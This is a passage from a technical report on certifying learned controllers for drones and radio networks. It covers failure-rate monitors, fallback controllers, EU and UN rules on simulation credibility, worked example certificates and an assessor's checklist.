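The logarithm has to reach ln 20 = 2.996, which takes about 2.996/0.01316 = 228 runs. The failure that brings the total to 20 usually carries it past 20, so the true average is somewhat higher, but no more than 311 runs. About seven of the first 228 runs fail, compared with about two at a 1% failure rate.

This assumes that the count starts when the failure rate rises. After 500 runs at 1%, the total would typically have fallen to about 0.01, and recovering would take another 350 runs. Engineers can reset the total to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but then the 5% limit no longer holds for as long as the monitor runs, and they would have to state the average time between false alarms instead.

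The examples below show how long it takes to collect 228 independent observations. The rates and correlations are invented, and the last two rows use the earlier formula for correlated cells as an approximation.

| What the monitor counts | Independent observations a day | Time to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| One drone making 20 independent flights a day | 20 | 11 days |
| One cell, with one result a night | 1 | 7.5 months |
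| One cell, with 24 decisions a night and a correlation of 0.5 | 1.9 | 4 months |
| 70 cells, with one result each a night and a correlation of 0.1 | 8.9 | 26 nights |

Correlated readings slow detection because they partly repeat the same information. If one storm causes ten failures in a row and the monitor counts each separately, the total rises by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which would trigger an alarm even if the long-run failure rate were still 1%. To keep false alarms within 5%, the operator has to give those ten readings much less weight, which leaves fewer effective observations a day. Combining 70 cells speeds up detection only if the problem affects most of them. A fault in one cell could still take months to detect from that cell's nightly results.

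Larger changes are much easier to detect. A monitor designed for a rise from 1% to 10% needs about 21 independent observations, plus a few for overshoot. A prediction monitor can be even faster, because it uses the size of each error instead of waiting for a failure. In OpenTwin's simulations, the average delay was 69 measurements when the error rose by half its usual standard deviation, and 2.5 when it rose by three standard deviations. But the operator still has to count failures, since a change can harm users without affecting the simulator's accuracy.

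### Fallback controllers and narrower ranges

After an alarm, the system usually switches first to a fallback controller. There must be separate evidence that the fallback is safe in the conditions where the learned controller is unreliable. In DLR's design, the fallback is a pilot, who sees the camera image, a warning light and a count of recently rejected images. A mobile operator could switch every cell back on and return to the rule it used before the learned controller.

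The alarm has to leave enough time for the switch. If the quadrotor's certificate requires at least 3.7 volts and landing can lower the voltage by 0.05 volts, the alarm must sound at 3.75 volts or higher. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes learned monitors that predict when a system is about to leave its ODD. Under Release 19, the operator also has to allow for the time a phone keeps using an unsuitable model before the base station turns it off. Near a limit, a system can switch back and forth, so engineers can require a period of stable conditions before the learned controller takes over again.

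If the failures come from a known condition, the operator can narrow the range to exclude it. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta) suggests also running monitors in simulation and using the results to refine the ODD. A proof that covers every point still applies to a smaller range. A guarantee on the average failure rate can become weaker. For example, if the smaller range contains 80% of the original test distribution, a 1% limit on failures becomes 1%/0.8, or 1.25%. Restoring the 1% limit requires new tests.

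### Changes that void the certificate

Whether a change voids a certificate depends on which of its assumptions no longer hold.

| Change | Effect on the certificate | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions briefly leave the range | It doesn't apply until they return | Use the fallback controller |
| The mix of conditions changes inside the range | An average guarantee may no longer hold, but an every-point guarantee does | Retest with the new mix |
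| Tests or failures reveal a missing parameter | The stated range is wrong | Add the parameter and test across its range |
| Engineers retrain the controller | Void, even if the range is unchanged | Test the new controller |
| A technician fits a different motor, a vendor updates the scheduler or an operator adds an xApp that affects the same cells | Void unless the tests covered the change | Repeat the real trials and gap measurements |
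| Engineers refit the simulator | Evidence from the old simulator no longer applies, but evidence from real trials alone does | Repeat the simulated tests and measure the gap again |
| The outcome monitor raises an alarm | Suspended until engineers find the cause | Use the fallback controller, then narrow the range or retest |

Repeating the simulated tests can take a long time. OpenTwin's simulator takes about 123 seconds to simulate eight seconds of a network with four cells and six phones. At that speed, simulating one six-hour night takes about 92 hours, and simulating the 299 nights needed for a 1% limit at 95% confidence would take about three years on one machine. With 299 machines it would take about four days, but another resynchronisation during that time would mean starting again.

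## Writing the certificate and judging it

Road vehicle regulators already accept simulated tests as part of the evidence for approving a self-driving system. Their rules are a useful model for a certificate, although they let the manufacturer set the most important numbers.

### What the EU asks of a simulator

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driving systems in fully automated vehicles. Part of it covers how to assess the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", the set of simulation tools a manufacturer uses to validate the driving system. The assessment must end by defining a range for the tools themselves, within which they can support an approval.

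To validate the tools, the manufacturer compares simulated and real measurements, such as positions, speeds or the moment when braking begins. Before seeing the results, it decides how closely they must agree and justifies that tolerance for the purpose of the test. Otherwise, engineers could always choose a tolerance that their simulator meets.

The manufacturer also has to estimate the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, parameters and structure, work out how it affects the results, and add safety margins to match. For structure, the European Commission suggests comparing the outputs of different modelling approaches. This comparison won't reveal an omission that all the models share, which is also a weakness of the disagreement penalty of As and colleagues.

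The rules on records are stricter. The manufacturer must store every version of the tools used to generate certification data, and be able to trace each result to the version that produced it. It must also be able to repeat any randomised simulation exactly, which lets an assessor replay a failure.

Other parts of the assessment are weaker. The credibility rules give no figure for the tolerance or the safety margin. They require enough validation scenarios to ensure that the tools perform the same way in scenarios outside the validated set, but no finite list of scenarios can establish this. The approval authority must assess the manufacturer's documents, but physical tests of the tools are optional. The authority also may not substitute its own judgement of the simulation team's expertise for the manufacturer's.

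The official approval certificate has entries for the operational design domain, the maximum speed and the software's identity. It has none for a failure rate, a confidence level or a measured gap, though the attached assessment report could include them. Under the legal standard, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. If human drivers crash once in a million trips, then by the zero-failure rule it takes about three million trips without a crash to show with 95% confidence that a system does no worse. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to want simulated trips to count.

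Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must report any operation outside the design domain within a month. It must also show every year that performance in service is consistent with the pre-launch assessment. These reports let the authority check the simulator's predictions after launch.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the credibility rules unchanged and added requirements for cars that park themselves. The new requirements are a step towards approving such cars in unlimited numbers, rather than limiting each type to 1,500 registrations a year. The authority sets the pass criteria, but the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that the system can detect. One test puts this object in up to eight places, including behind a curve and near the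 top of a downward ramp. Readers can therefore learn little from a pass unless they know the object's size.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving with the same technical requirements. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that countries write the Global Technical Regulation into their own law, while under UN Regulation No. 185 participating countries recognise one another's approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet "strict credibility criteria" and that automated driving systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. It also reports that the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after adoption.

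Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* describes the draft from the viewpoint of rFpro, which sells driving simulators. The draft requires manufacturers to document their tools' scope, assumptions and numerical errors, and to explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. It doesn't set a required level of fidelity, but quality should be proportionate to the risk.

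The draft regulation's credibility requirements also cover track and road tests, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is sensible because real trials can also mislead, for example when every test flight starts with a fresh battery.

Guidance on interpreting the rules is still in draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum will consider the draft in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027. Regulators also want to extend virtual testing to other vehicle rules. At a workshop in May, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), they listed uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points they still had to agree on.

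### Aircraft and radio networks

In aviation, EASA lists the completeness and representativeness of data sets among the main challenges for machine learning. Simulated data can be complete without being representative, because a simulator can fill every cell of the operating range with flights that don't match real ones.

Learned radio controllers seem to have no comparable certification scheme. The offline validation that Open RAN specifications require doesn't show how often a model will fail in a live network. An operator that wants a certificate has to decide for itself what to put in it.

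### A certificate for the quadrotor

All the numbers in this certificate are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Controller | One frozen network, identified by a fingerprint (a code computed from its file that changes if the file does) |
| Range | Indoor hovering; payload up to 8 grams; wind up to 2 m/s; battery between 3.7 and 4.2 volts at rest before take-off, and at least 3.8 volts if the payload exceeds 6 grams; motors and propellers undamaged |
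| Property | The aircraft stays within 20 cm of its set point for one minute |
| Violation probability | At most 1% of flights, on average over payload, wind and voltage drawn uniformly from the range |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Simulated evidence | 729 runs in each of 76 cells, none straying more than 14 cm |
| Measured gap | In 59 paired flights, the real aircraft strayed at most 6 cm further than the simulated one |
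| Real trials | 473 flights with one failure, the most that the test plan allowed |
| Monitors | Payload and voltage before take-off; wind during flight, with an alarm at 1.8 m/s; a running count of failures |
| Fallback | A conventional controller lands the aircraft; it made 59 test landings in winds up to 2.5 m/s without a failure |
| Void after | Retraining; a different type of motor, propeller or battery; discovery of a missing parameter |

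Early simulations showed that the heaviest payloads were unsafe on a weak battery, so the engineers excluded that corner. They divided the rest into 76 cells, each spanning 2 grams, 0.5 m/s and 0.1 volts; the excluded corner would have added four more. Next they measured the gap and tightened the simulated limit from 20 cm to 14 cm to allow for it. They then ran new simulations in every cell before flying the 473 trials.

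The 1% limit comes from the 473 real flights alone. The simulated runs put the failure rate in simulation at no more than 1%, but the 59 paired flights show only that the gap exceeds 6 cm in at most 5% of flights. Together, the simulated runs and paired flights would support a weaker limit of 6%, with 90% confidence.

The simulations are more useful for finding small regions where the controller fails. Each cell had only six real flights on average, and six successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in that cell. The 729 simulated runs would probably reveal such a region if the simulator models the cause of the failures.

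An owner should also compare the test distribution with the intended use. Payloads above 6 grams account for 16 of the 76 cells. If every flight in service carried such a payload, the certificate would guarantee a failure rate of at most 4.75%, not 1%.

### A certificate for the energy-saving controller

This operator has divided its network into 100 areas. Cells on the border of an area always stay on, so that the controller in one area has little effect on neighboring areas. The numbers in this example are also invented.

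| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Controller | One frozen network and its switch-off thresholds, identified by a fingerprint |
| Range | Midnight to 6 a.m., except on holidays and the nights of big matches; a 5G cell may switch off only if its load is below 20% and at least two 4G neighbours are on and below 50% load; no missing readings or faulty neighbours; software, antenna settings and other xApps as tested |
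| Property | No user requesting data gets less than 5 Mbps for 15 minutes; a lost connection counts as zero |
| Violation probability | At most 5% of area-nights (one area on one night) |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Simulated evidence | 299 nights in a digital twin, in which no user's 15-minute average fell below 6.8 Mbps |
| Measured gap | On the 59 trial nights, the worst-served user got at most 1.5 Mbps less than the twin predicted |
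| Real trials | 59 nights over ten weeks, with one randomly drawn area each night; no failures and no return to the old rule because of poor service |
| Monitors | The calendar; load, faults and software versions every 15 minutes; the twin's uncorrected error; a count of failed area-nights |
| Fallback | Switch every cell on and return to the old rule |
| Void after | Retraining; a scheduler update; a new xApp or changed antenna settings in the area; six months |

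The certificate drops the earlier draft's limit on users arriving from other areas, because the operator can't count them in time. The operating range therefore includes sudden arrivals, and the trial nights have to include them as often as they occur in service.

A 5% limit is weak for a network of this size, since it allows an average of five failing areas a night. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 trial nights, and the vendor might well update the scheduler before they ended. The operator could reasonably start with the 5% certificate in only a few areas, then lower the limit as evidence accumulates.

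Subtracting the gap from the lowest simulated throughput leaves 5.3 Mbps, just above the requirement. But, as with the quadrotor, combining the simulated result with the gap supports a limit of only 6%, which is worse than the limit the live nights support alone. The twin was more useful before the trial, when the operator could use it to reject poor controllers without disturbing customers.

The six-month expiry is a precaution, because ten weeks in spring include no August or December nights and traffic can drift without any single event that would void the certificate. If the failure rate rose from 5% to 15%, the outcome monitor would need about 43 independent results to detect it. With a correlation of 0.1 between areas, all 100 areas together would supply the equivalent in about five nights.

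### An assessor's checks, in order

The first two checks come first because failing either one leaves no certificate for the controller on the real system.

1. Establish that the real system was real. The check has failed if the "real" environment turns out to be software. The "real" network of Li and colleagues and the "production" environments in Dejavu's tests were both altered simulators, as their papers explain. When a report is unclear, the assessor can look at the timing. Ten thousand one-minute flights take almost a week, even without a pause between them.

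2. Match the controller in service to the one in the tests. A different fingerprint means that someone changed the controller, even if the developer calls the change minor. In the stunt-driving tests, changing just two thresholds moved the pass rate between 0% and 56%. A controller that keeps learning in service has no fixed fingerprint, so it fails this check as soon as it updates.

3. Compare the date of the stated range with the date of the first trial. A range that engineers chose after seeing the results often has a limit just short of a failure, or small holes where failures occurred. Suppose a quadrotor fails in 5% of flights whatever the conditions, and its engineers remove every cell that contains a failure. Of the 76 cells, about 56 would remain, with about 330 flights and no failures. That looks like enough for a 1% limit, but the aircraft would still fail in 5% of flights in those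 cells. The remedy is a fresh set of trials inside the new range. The same check applies to the pass criterion and the number of trials.

4. Account for every trial. Missing numbers in the log are a bad sign, and so are failures that someone later relabelled as set-up faults. Some exclusions are legitimate. For example, the stunt-driving simulator reported collisions while it was resetting the scene. But the rule for excluding trials has to be in the test plan, and it has to apply to successes as well. The log should also include earlier controllers that failed the test.

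5. Trace the measured gap to its source. The check has failed if the gap report names another site, another controller or an earlier version of the simulator. A quadruped's gap on a laboratory floor was too small for a ramp, even with the same controller. Until engineers measure the gap again, any claim that depends on it applies only where they took the original measurements.

6. Find a measurement for every condition in the range. If there is none, nobody will know when the system leaves the range. The quadrotor certificate above fails this check, because it requires undamaged motors and propellers but none of its monitors looks for damage. An inspection before each flight would fix that.

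7. Repeat some of the real trials. A small sample can't confirm a low failure rate, since a controller that fails 1% of the time has an 82% chance of completing 20 flights without a failure. But it can expose a certificate that is badly wrong. A controller that fails 20% of the time has only about a 1% chance of completing all 20. Cao and colleagues' combined controller, which crashed on the real quadrotor, would probably not have survived this test.
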